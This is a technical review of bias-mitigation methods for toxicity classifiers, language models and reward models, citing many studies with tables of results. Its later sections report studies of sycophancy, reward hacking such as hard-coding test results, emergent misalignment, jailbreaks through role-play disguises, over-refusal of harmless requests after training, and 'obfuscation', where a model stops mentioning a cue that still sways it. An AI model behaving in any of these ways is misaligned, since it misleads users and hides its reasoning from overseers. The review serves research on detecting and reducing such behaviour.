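*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) describes a penalty on attention that applies to every word. If a token's attention weights are concentrated on one or two tokens, its representation contains little context, and the paper treats this as a sign of overfitting to that word. Entropy measures the concentration:

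H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij

Here a_ij is token i's weight on token j. In "Some people are gay", suppose that the weights for "gay" are 0.97 on itself and 0.01 on each of the other three words. The entropy is then 0.17, compared with a maximum of 1.39 when all four weights are equal. The extra loss term is larger when entropy is low, so training pushes each token's weights to spread across more of the sentence.

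BERT trained this way matched or exceeded the best earlier methods at detecting hate speech and on measures of bias, across three collections of English and Italian text. Developers can also use the tokens with the lowest entropy as a list of suspicious words to inspect.

The method has two weaknesses as a replacement for the prediction-difference penalty. Entropy cannot separate a group name from an insult, which may deserve strong influence in any context. Wider attention also doesn't guarantee equal scores. Dong and Quan found that even equal attention left a gap in a standard transformer, so a developer who uses this method still needs a swap test.

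### Words that accompany a group

A proxy is a feature other than the listed terms that carries the same group information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a proxy can be a single feature, such as a name on a résumé, or a combination, such as a person's browsing history. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* (Haque, Xu and Yuan, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to ignore "Muslim" but wrongly flags a sentence because of the word "quran".

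Their example is hypothetical, but ordinary training could easily produce it. Suppose that 60% of the training comments about Muslims are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments, and that 90% of the comments containing "quran" are about Muslims. If the word has no other connection with toxicity, the toxic share of comments containing it is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. The ordinary loss therefore favours a high score for "quran". The penalty does not prevent this, because masking "Muslim" leaves "quran" in both versions of the comment. If a comment contains "quran" but no sensitive term, it has no masked version, so the penalty does not apply to it.

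The most detailed evidence comes from a different task, predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations. They deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", so the classifier's output could not depend on those words. For gender g and occupation y, the true positive rate is then

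TPR_g = P(h(R) = y | G = g, Y = y).

Whatever h is, this rate is certain to be equal for men and women only if the remaining words have the same distribution for both genders within each occupation. To check this, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained further classifiers to guess gender from the shortened biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. A model that uses only which words appear reached 65.5% accuracy and a neural network reached 68.2%, compared with 50% for chance. Too many words correlate with gender for it to be feasible to delete them all.

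The remaining information affected the predictions. With every word present, the simpler occupation classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those it recognised. Deleting the gendered words narrowed such gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The gaps still tended to disadvantage the minority gender in each occupation. For the neural network, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap fell only from 0.82 to 0.74.

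After the deletion, the network gave more attention to "women", "husband" and "wife". It also gave more attention to "she" when the researchers put that word back, although it had never seen the word in training. The researchers attribute this to the word embeddings, which came from other text and already connected "she" with related words. The prediction-difference penalty should avoid the problem with "she", because the listed word stays in the training text and the penalty applies when masking it changes the network's output, but it does not stop the network from using "husband".

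In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained a word-count model on the same biographies and then set its weights for gendered words to zero. Swapping those words no longer changed the model's output, so its swap gap was exactly zero, but the true positive rates of men and women still differed in most occupations. The model had learned its other weights while the gendered words were available. Training with a penalty could leave larger differences in true positive rates if it made the model rely more on proxies, as Jung and colleagues' image classifier did with hair length.

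Chen and colleagues found that swapped training copies did little to reduce the difference in true positive rates. Combining the copies with methods that balance the data between groups, such as resampling or reweighting, gave the best overall results on pair and group measures. The penalty could replace the copies in this combination, although they did not test that.

### Finding and reducing reliance on proxies

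Haque and colleagues look for proxies with a second model that predicts the group from the text. They rank the words in each text by importance to this group model, and separately by importance to the main classifier. They then compare the top k% of each ranking by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both sets. If each set has five words and three are shared, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. They average the overlap over different values of k to get a score between 0 and 1, and treat about 0.5 as the level without indirect bias.

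Their remedy adds λ cos(A_f, A_g)² to the loss, where A_f and A_g are the attention weights of the main classifier and the group model. The table gives results for comments about Black and white people:

| Training | Accuracy | TPR gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 0.181 | 0.717 |
| Resampling | 94.0% | 0.016 | 0.709 |
| Resampling and attention penalty | 91.6% | 0.038 | 0.525 |
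| Adversarial training | 91.6% | 0.036 | 0.702 |
| Adversarial training and attention penalty | 87.5% | 0.050 | 0.637 |

Resampling nearly closed the gap between the groups without changing the overlap. The attention penalty reduced the overlap, but it widened the gap slightly and lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 4.1 points. On this evidence, resampling seems the better first choice for a developer who mainly wants equal error rates.

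The overlap score is more useful for finding suspicious words than for deciding whether a classifier is fair. A gendered insult is evidence of both toxicity and the target's gender, so a good classifier and the group model should both rank it highly. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that no public dataset marks which words are proxies, and that their method depends on the quality of the group model.

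A more direct test is to remove every explicit group term from résumés and change only the proxies. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, started with 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders, and left the qualifications unchanged. The language models tested on identifying the intended ethnicity had F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect. For Gemini 3 Flash, removing the languages reduced the score from 0.972 to 0.130. Across 18 models, hiring decisions favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the test shows that models can act on proxies but not how often real résumés contain such clear ones.

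The format of the test can also produce a false sign of bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons between résumés. When a model had to choose one of two, one group appeared to be selected only 39% as often as the other, because of the forced choice and the order of the résumés. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing ties and running each comparison in both orders. A toxicity classifier that scores each text separately avoids the order problem.

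Developers can also intervene inside a language model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) signalled race on anonymous résumés through membership of the alumni networks of two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. Removing the directions in the model's internal activity that represent race significantly reduced the bias. The researchers had found these directions using separate synthetic data, which supports the idea that the model was inferring race and not just reacting to a college's prestige.

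### Dialect and writing style

Dialect shows in spelling, grammar and many small word choices at once, so there is no single word for the penalty to mask. *The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a sentiment classifier, which correctly labelled a friendly message containing "Yes, I going to be a great guest!" as positive. The classifier labelled the message negative when it had "Yup" and "goin" in place of "Yes" and "going". The replacements are more common among African American writers.

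To study the cause, Liu and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative tweets overall, but split them unevenly between two groups of authors. Four fifths of one group's tweets were positive, compared with one fifth of the other's. The resulting sentiment classifier labelled 47.0% of negative tweets by white authors as positive, compared with 23.4% of those by Black authors. It labelled 21.3% of positive tweets by white authors as negative, compared with 62.8% of those by Black authors. The classifier received no information about the authors except their text. The imbalance was artificial, so these figures show how the bias can arise but not how large it is in practice.

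Their remedy adds a layer that gives each word a weight. Training adjusts the layer to make the main classifier more accurate and to make a second classifier, which predicts the author's group, less accurate. For sentiment, this reduced the difference in false positive rates from 23.6 to 6.1 points and the difference in false negative rates from 41.5 to 4.6, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.6%. It worked much less well for hate speech, where the difference in false negative rates fell from 37.2 to 17.1 points but the difference in false positive rates fell only from 78.6 to 76.0.

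Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, train three networks together. The first selects a few words from a tweet and masks the rest. The second predicts toxicity from the selected words. The third makes the same prediction but also knows the tweet's "environment", such as its dialect. If this knowledge helps, the selected words must mean different things in different environments. The first network therefore minimises

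L_i + L_reg + λ max(0, L_i − L_e),

where L_i is the loss without the environment, L_e is the loss with it, and L_reg keeps the selection short and unbroken. If L_i is 0.30 and L_e is 0.25, for example, the last term is 0.05λ.

Chuang and colleagues defined the environments either by dialect or by the kinds of listed words in a tweet (mentions of minorities, slurs and swear words). They compared both versions with deleting all the listed words:

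| Training | Overall F1 | False positives, neutral mentions of minorities | False positives, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7 | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3% | 18.7% |
| Environments based on words | 91.0 | 3.4% | 19.6% |
| Environments based on dialect | 91.0 | 3.4% | 14.0% |

In the third row, false positives on mentions of minorities fell by more than half, but those on African American English rose by 2.7 points. Testing only sensitive terms would have missed that increase. Using dialect to define the environments lowered both rates. However, F1 on tweets with neutral mentions of minorities fell from 90.1 to 85.9, so the classifier must have missed more of the toxic tweets in that group.

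A simpler method did about as well on dialect. In earlier results that Chuang and colleagues cite, Zhou and colleagues trained a larger RoBERTa on only the hardest third of the data. False positives on African American English fell from 16.8% to 13.7%, and overall F1 rose slightly. Both studies used a model to guess the dialect from a tweet's words, so the figures describe a style of writing rather than a known group of authors.

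Average rates can also hide new errors. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) examined tweets whose classification changed after training to reduce dialect bias. The new classifier flagged some harmless tweets in African American English that the old one had not flagged. Developers should read a sample of the changed classifications before they replace a classifier.

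### Topics that a classifier associates with toxicity

A classifier can treat a harmless comment as toxic because of its topic, even if the comment contains no group name or insult. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, ran GPT-4o on harmless comments from three datasets and found that roughly half of its false positives contained no offensive term. But comments without such terms were more than five times as common in the data, so the false positive rate was still much higher for comments that had them.

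To find the associations behind these errors, Wang and colleagues prompted three other models to describe an imagined author and situation for each comment. They then measured whether a given topic was closer in meaning to the imagined scene than to the comment. Politics, debate and conspiracy were closer to the scene more often for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly accepted ones. The differences for racial topics were much smaller. An imagined scene does not reliably explain a model's decision, so the researchers also tested the effect of topics directly.

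They placed an opening such as "In a discussion about politics" before each of 5,000 harmless comments. The table gives the change in the false positive rate compared with a neutral opening, in percentage points:

| Topic of the opening | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Workplace | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
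| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

The topic affects the decision, but only slightly. The largest change, 1.16 points, is a net increase of 58 comments out of 5,000. These models are old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

A developer can run the same test on a small toxicity classifier by adding neutral openings about religion, immigration or marriage. Wang and colleagues did not test a remedy, but adding harmless comments on the affected topics to the training data is a reasonable first attempt, since Dixon and colleagues had some success doing this for identity terms.

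### Wrong lessons from edited training data

Edited examples can teach a classifier that a group name is a sign of hate. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied small edits made to *reverse* a text's label. For example, changing "I hate women" to "I hate Mondays" turns a sexist sentence into a harmless one. Only the word "women" changes, so training on both sentences makes the classifier treat that word as stronger evidence of sexism.

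Sen and colleagues trained BERT with and without such edits and tested it on tweets that contain identity terms, and on the HateCheck test suite:

| Task and test | False positives, original data | False positives, with edits | Missed, original data | Missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
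| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

False positives rose in three of the four tests, while misses fell in all four. Part of the rise may therefore come from the classifier flagging more of everything, which a higher threshold could correct. False positives did not rise in the hate speech test on HateCheck, which included statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" that the classifier trained with edits learned to accept.

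On HateCheck, false positives were highest when the edits changed identity terms or gendered words. An equal mix of these edits and others, such as adding a negation, reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering F1.

These results do not apply directly to the prediction-difference penalty, because its pairs should have the *same* output. Training on them weakens the connection between a group name and the label. The results do apply if a developer leaves asymmetric pairs out of the penalty and adds the edited copies to the training data with their own labels. For example, labelling "That's so gay" toxic and "That's so straight" harmless teaches the classifier that "gay" is the toxic part. A developer who adds such copies should also add harmless sentences containing "gay" and toxic sentences that remain toxic after a swap.

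### A test plan

A developer should run four tests in addition to the usual swap test, using the threshold that the classifier will have in practice:

1. *Held-out terms.* Leave about a quarter of the sensitive terms out of training, including some phrases and altered spellings. Swap them with one another and with the listed terms, and report the two gaps separately.
2. *Natural text.* Use unedited comments from the platform where the classifier will run, including comments in the dialects that people use there. This also avoids the unnatural inputs that masking produces. Read a sample of the comments whose classification changed after training with the penalty.
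3. *Proxy-only text.* Collect harmless comments that concern a group but contain no listed term, such as comments about mosques or Pride marches. Replace the associated words with counterparts for another group, check that the meaning is still comparable, and compare the scores. Then train a model to predict the group from comments without the listed terms, and inspect the words on which both models rely.
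4. *Errors by group.* Report true positive and true negative rates for each group separately. The trade-off between harmless and toxic comments in *UNMASK* reached about six points for some groups, although average accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points between methods. Also count the harmless comments with very high scores. Surana found that two fairness methods improved the AUC for harmless comments about groups, but gave 1.5% to 4.3% of those comments a toxicity score above 0.99. Ordinary training gave none of them such a score, so a website that automatically deletes comments above 0.99 would have removed more harmless comments after the "improvement".

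## The same training for language models and reward models

A toxicity classifier gives each comment a single score, so the penalty can use the difference between two scores. A language model that answers questions draws each token from a probability distribution, so it can give two good answers to the same prompt that have few words in common. Different wording is therefore weak evidence that a sensitive term changed anything important.

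Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a *consistency function* that has to replace the subtraction. The function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) takes two related prompts, x₁ and x₂, and their answers, y₁ and y₂. For example, φ could be 0 if the answers agree in substance and −1 if they do not. Training raises the average of φ over the model's own answers, while an ordinary objective keeps the answers useful.

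No formula can determine whether two answers agree in substance, so each training method compares something simpler, such as the answers' tokens, the network's internal activations, how often a particular behaviour occurs, or the scores another model gives the answers.

### Matching responses or activations

Most work on consistency training concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user. In a typical pair of prompts, the *clean* prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the *wrapped* prompt is the same question plus a statement that the user prefers one of the wrong answers.

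Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it in two steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt with its original weights.
2. Training makes that answer, y, more likely as a response to the wrapped prompt. It minimises −log π(y | wrapped prompt), where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer.

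BCT uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt in place of a human label. CLP moves both outputs in a pair towards each other, but BCT keeps the clean answer fixed and moves only the other one. This makes sense for an irrelevant cue, because the prompt without the cue is the better guide. It is harder to apply to "a Black patient" and "a white patient", where neither prompt is the clean one.

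Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the network's internal state while it reads the two prompts. The loss is

average over t and l of ‖h(t, l, wrapped) − h₀(t, l, clean)‖²,

where h is the list of activations at token t and layer l, and h₀ is the same list from the original model, which training holds fixed. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable. In "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?", the shared ending is the question after the cue.

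An earlier experiment suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues ran the small model Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting the activations in a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

The table shows the results of training Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model from Google. The last column gives accuracy without any cue on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

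| Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Answers from an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% |

BCT reduced the failure rate from 14.0% to 10.8%, a drop of about a quarter. The improvement with ACT was within the margin of error. Both methods worked better on models that were more sycophantic before training. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of wrong suggestions the model avoided rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and to 80.1% with ACT.

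The model in the last row was trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and lost 24 points on MMLU, which shows why the model should supply its own targets. DPO used the same clean answers as BCT but also made the model's current answers to the wrapped prompts less likely. DPO was the best method on Gemma 2 2B and the worst on Gemini.

BCT can also teach a model to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to refuse harmful requests hidden inside role-play and similar disguises. The success rate of these attacks on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9% with BCT and to 52.2% with ACT. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. The researchers expect that adding suitable harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals.

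*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also tried matching attention weights and the activations inside the network's feed-forward layers. Both methods reduced sycophancy more than BCT did on average over five models. However, when a user repeatedly rejects its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts to write as if in distress, and BCT nearly eliminated this while ACT and both new methods made it worse. Developers who match internal states therefore still need to test the model's answers.

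### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Matching whole responses can hide a cue's influence without removing it. A clean answer never refers to the user's preference, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. BCT therefore makes a sentence such as "you suggested B, so I looked at B first" less likely, whether or not the suggestion affected the final choice. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this result *obfuscation*. Obfuscation makes the model's written reasoning less useful for detecting bias.

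Their alternative compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Let T be 1 if an answer picks the option that the cue suggests, and 0 otherwise. The model answers each prompt many times. Let p be the share of answers to the wrapped prompt with T = 1, and p_ref the same share for the clean prompt. Each answer to the wrapped prompt then receives the reward

−(p − p_ref)(T − p).

Reinforcement learning makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of its answers with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates approach each other. If the rate with the cue fell below the rate without it, the signs would reverse, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid an option merely because the user suggested it.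 The rest of the answer, including any mention of the cue, does not affect the reward.

The method also works without a clean prompt, because p_ref can be the average rate over all versions of a prompt. A developer could apply this to yes-or-no decisions about applicants who differ only in their group, although Imran and colleagues tested the method only on sycophancy.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B on prompts that include an argument for a wrong option. They then tested both models with this cue and five others on the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions. They measured how often adding a cue switched the answer to the suggested option and, when it did, how often the response mentioned the cue.

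| | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, trained cue | larger reduction | smaller reduction |
| Switches, other cues, Llama | reduced | reduced about equally |
| Switches, other cues, GPT OSS | no clear change | reduced |
| Mentions, trained cue | much rarer in both models | rarer in GPT OSS only |
| Mentions, other cues | much rarer in both models | no significant fall |

As a control, the researchers trained with BCT on pairs of identical clean prompts. The mention rate stayed close to its original level, so the fall comes from training the model to respond the same way with and without the cue, not from further training in general.

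Part of the fall in the mention rate could still come from a change in which answers the researchers counted. The models' answers are partly random, so some switches happen by chance. Suppose that the cue causes 20 of 30 switches, and the model mentions the cue in 18 of those 20 but in none of the other 10. The mention rate is 60%. If training prevents 15 of the 20 switches caused by the cue, and the model mentions the cue just as often in the remaining five, the expected rate falls to 4.5 out of 15, or 30%, without any increase in concealment. This cannot explain the whole contrast, because rate matching on Llama reduced switches on the other cues about as much as BCT did and largely preserved the mentions.

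Rate matching needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions, each in two versions, and sampled 128 answers to each version, for a total of 16,384 answers. BCT used 2,048 questions with one target answer each, plus 2,048 ordinary instructions.

A reward based only on the final choice does not guarantee honest reasoning. If nearly every answer that mentions the cue also follows it, penalising answers that follow the cue also penalises mentioning it. That may be why mentions of the trained cue fell in GPT OSS. The researchers counted even indirect references as mentions, so a monitor who did not know about the cue would probably notice fewer of them.

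### When consistency strengthens a fault

Consistency training copies the model's existing behaviour from one prompt to another, so it can also spread bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to have one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the expected results of a test.
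- *Emergent misalignment*: generally harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation*: relying on an irrelevant word or topic, such as "ambiance" in a restaurant review, to predict the rating.
- *Sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They compared seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT. The table gives the average change in how often the fault occurred, in percentage points, and the share of 20 runs in which it became rarer:

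| Fault | Change, ACT | Runs improved, ACT | Change, BCT | Runs improved, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |

The large reductions in the first two rows and the increase in sycophancy with ACT are very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase with BCT is less certain, because sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. The third row is the closest to a classifier that reacts to a group's name, but neither of its results is statistically significant.

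The increase in sycophancy seems to contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, who used the same two methods to reduce it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Training carried a model's behaviour on clean prompts over to other prompts. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave good answers to clean prompts, but the deliberately faulty models often gave sycophantic answers even to those.

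The effect of consistency training also depends on the type of fault. Africa and Mani suggest that it removes behaviour that varies from one version of a prompt to another and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. As evidence, they compared how two sizes of Llama answered the same prompts. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The two models' answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

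Some of the improvement does not depend on consistency. When the researchers trained models on their own single most likely answer to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points), but it rose by 7.8 points with a method in which the model first revises its answer, so the revision or selection step seems to cause at least part of the harm.

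Ordinary training as an assistant protected against the problem. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama models but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and repeating all safety tests afterwards. These precautions matter because their own models' average compliance score on a test of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

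### Prompts that differ in race or gender

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, bring this training back to sensitive terms. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts, of which 1,636 differ in race (Black or white) and 946 in gender (female or male). The prompts come from four public collections that cover health advice, general requests and questions about public figures. One language model wrote the pairs, and another checked them and gave each one of three labels, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

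| Label | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the group information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if the group changes what a correct answer contains, which can happen because the answer must list different people, a health risk differs, or one version describes something impossible. These correspond to the asymmetric pairs that a user of the penalty should leave out. Dependent pairs make up 15% of this collection, and another 18% are open to dispute.

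#### Ordinary reinforcement learning widens the differences

The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 10,000 conversations that didn't refer to people. This model treated groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the invariant pairs. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, scores them. Training makes answers that score above average more likely.

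This made the answers more helpful but also widened the differences between groups. Demir and colleagues measured these differences with *forced-choice tests*, in which the model picks from fixed options, and with open answers. One of the forced-choice tests, DiscrimEval, asks for yes-or-no decisions about a person, and the researchers compared the log odds of "yes" between groups in 70 scenarios. Three other language models rated the open answers for equal substance, equal assumptions about the user's ability, neutral tone, and the absence of unrequested comments about the group.

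Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the largest DiscrimEval gap of all the methods tested. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment and the lowest ratings on all four criteria for open answers. The problem did not show up on BBQ, another forced-choice test, where ordinary reinforcement learning looked about as unbiased as the other methods.

#### The reward model reacts to the prompt

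The reward model is part of the cause. Demir and colleagues took answers that contain no group terms and had the reward model score each one under both prompts. Any difference in score must then come from the prompt. The table gives the score under the white or male prompt minus the score under the Black or female prompt:

| | All answers | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
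|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The white prompt received the higher score in 69.0% of the comparisons, and the male prompt in 73.8%.

This kind of training compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a constant preference for white prompts would not affect it. Adding 0.24 to all 16 scores leaves their order and spacing unchanged. But the last two columns differ, so the preference is not constant. Switching from the Black prompt to the white one raises the score of an answer written for the white prompt by 0.331 and that of an answer written for the Black prompt by 0.153, a difference of 0.178. The reward model therefore favours answers written for the group that the prompt names, and the language model learns to write different answers for each group.

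#### Four ways to compare the answers

Demir and colleagues tested four additions to ordinary reinforcement learning. Below, x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are answers to them, and r(x, y) is the score for answer y under prompt x.

*Response matching* is the method most similar to the penalty for classifiers. At each token of an answer, it compares the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It adds the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she".

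*Reward symmetrisation* scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average,

½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Here τ is a program that swaps group terms, so "she can call her doctor" becomes "he can call his doctor". The average does not penalise a difference between the two scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it ranks above an answer that scores 5 under both.

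*Reward expectation matching* compares the average score of the answers to x, written μ, with the average score of the answers to x′, written μ′. It adds the loss ½(μ − μ′)². In practice, each answer's reward changes by

−α × (gap between the two averages) × (the answer's score − the average score of the other answers to the same prompt),

with the opposite sign for the prompt that has the lower average. This has the same form as Imran and colleagues' reward, with a score in place of the yes-or-no behaviour. Suppose the averages are 8 and 6 and α is 0.1. For the prompt with the higher average, an answer that scores 9 loses 0.2 and an answer that scores 7 gains 0.2. For the other prompt, better answers gain. The method therefore narrows the gap partly by making the better-served group's answers worse, although the ordinary reward still favours good answers to both prompts.

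A more serious problem is that scores under different prompts are not comparable. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the *same* prompt, of which people preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. It minimises

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Adding a constant to every score under one prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the constant. If the reward model adds 0.24 under the white prompt, the average scores of two identical sets of answers differ by 0.24. Training would then push the answers to be different to close this false gap.

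*Transformed reward expectation matching* avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It takes the answers to x′, swaps their group terms with τ, and scores them under x alongside the answers to x. It then does the same under x′ and minimises

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E is the average over the model's answers. Any constant that belongs to a prompt now appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains is the difference between what the model writes for one group and what it writes for the other.

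The swap program uses fixed rules because it has to process every answer during training. It leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged and uses the neighbouring words to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". It does not change names, and it swaps terms even when they refer to someone other than the person in the prompt.

#### What each method achieved

All four methods reached about the same helpfulness score as ordinary reinforcement learning on prompts that mention no people. They differed in how they treated groups:

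| Method | Result | Typical remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | Good on forced choices, poor on open answers | Added phrases about the group |
| Reward symmetrisation | Fewer stereotypes and differences in tone | Whole paragraphs about the group |
| Reward expectation matching | Better than ordinary training on open answers | Different framing and content |
| Transformed version | Best on open answers | Unrequested comments and disclaimers |

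Response matching failed, which is the most useful result for anyone who wants to transfer the classifier penalty directly. One pair of prompts asked about the role of a male or female "change management executive". The answer about the man described strategy, staff and risk, while the answer about the woman said she was responsible for gender inclusion and tracking gender-specific targets. The pair scored only 27 out of 100 in the ratings, yet the divergence between the two next-token distributions was just 0.007.

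The two prompts can produce very different answers even when the average divergence is small. The divergence is at most 0.69 per token, so an average of 0.007 over 500 tokens is enough for the prompts to lead to completely different words at five of them. The loss compares predictions after the *same* preceding text, so once the word "inclusion" appears, both versions of the prompt predict similar words after it. The five differences therefore add little to the penalty, even though a reader would see two different job descriptions. The same penalty works well in a forced-choice test, where the answer is a single token.

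Demir and colleagues suggest that reward symmetrisation produces long comments about the group because the reward model gives them high scores under both prompts. Averaging the two scores does not discourage such comments.

The transformed version did best on open answers. The methods slowed the growth of the differences, but none returned the model to the even treatment it had before reinforcement learning. With reward expectation matching, the DiscrimEval gap ended far above its starting value.

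The ratings are imperfect. Each rating model saw only one answer and had to infer how it would have read for the other group. It could detect a stereotype but not, for instance, a useful step missing from only one group's answer. On the starting model's answers to invariant prompts, the three rating models agreed exactly 81% of the time, but most ratings were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was low (average weighted kappa 0.26). The researchers chose the value of α partly because it gave the transformed version its best rating, which may make that method look slightly better than it is.

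A direct comparison supports the ranking. The researchers scored the answers written for each group and the swapped answers written for the other group under the same prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the difference between the two sets of scores. All four methods reduced it, and reward symmetrisation and the transformed version reduced it the most.

#### Keeping the differences that matter

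In another experiment, Demir and colleagues also trained on dependent pairs and on prompts that mention no people. They applied reward symmetrisation or the transformed version only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else. This is the language-model equivalent of leaving asymmetric pairs out of the penalty.

The selective approach mostly worked for open answers. On dependent prompts, both methods kept the quality rating close to its starting value, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it. On agnostic prompts, both methods scored higher than ordinary training, whether the rating criteria favoured equal or tailored answers.

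The forced-choice results were worse. The DiscrimEval gap grew as much as under ordinary training, so the earlier advantage on that test disappeared. The transformed version also gave fewer correct answers to questions that call for different treatment, even though the researchers had not applied it to dependent pairs. Training on invariant pairs apparently made the model somewhat less likely to distinguish between groups in general.

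### Making the reward model itself invariant

If the reward model caused part of the problem, a developer could correct it before reinforcement learning starts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the reward model's training loss:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

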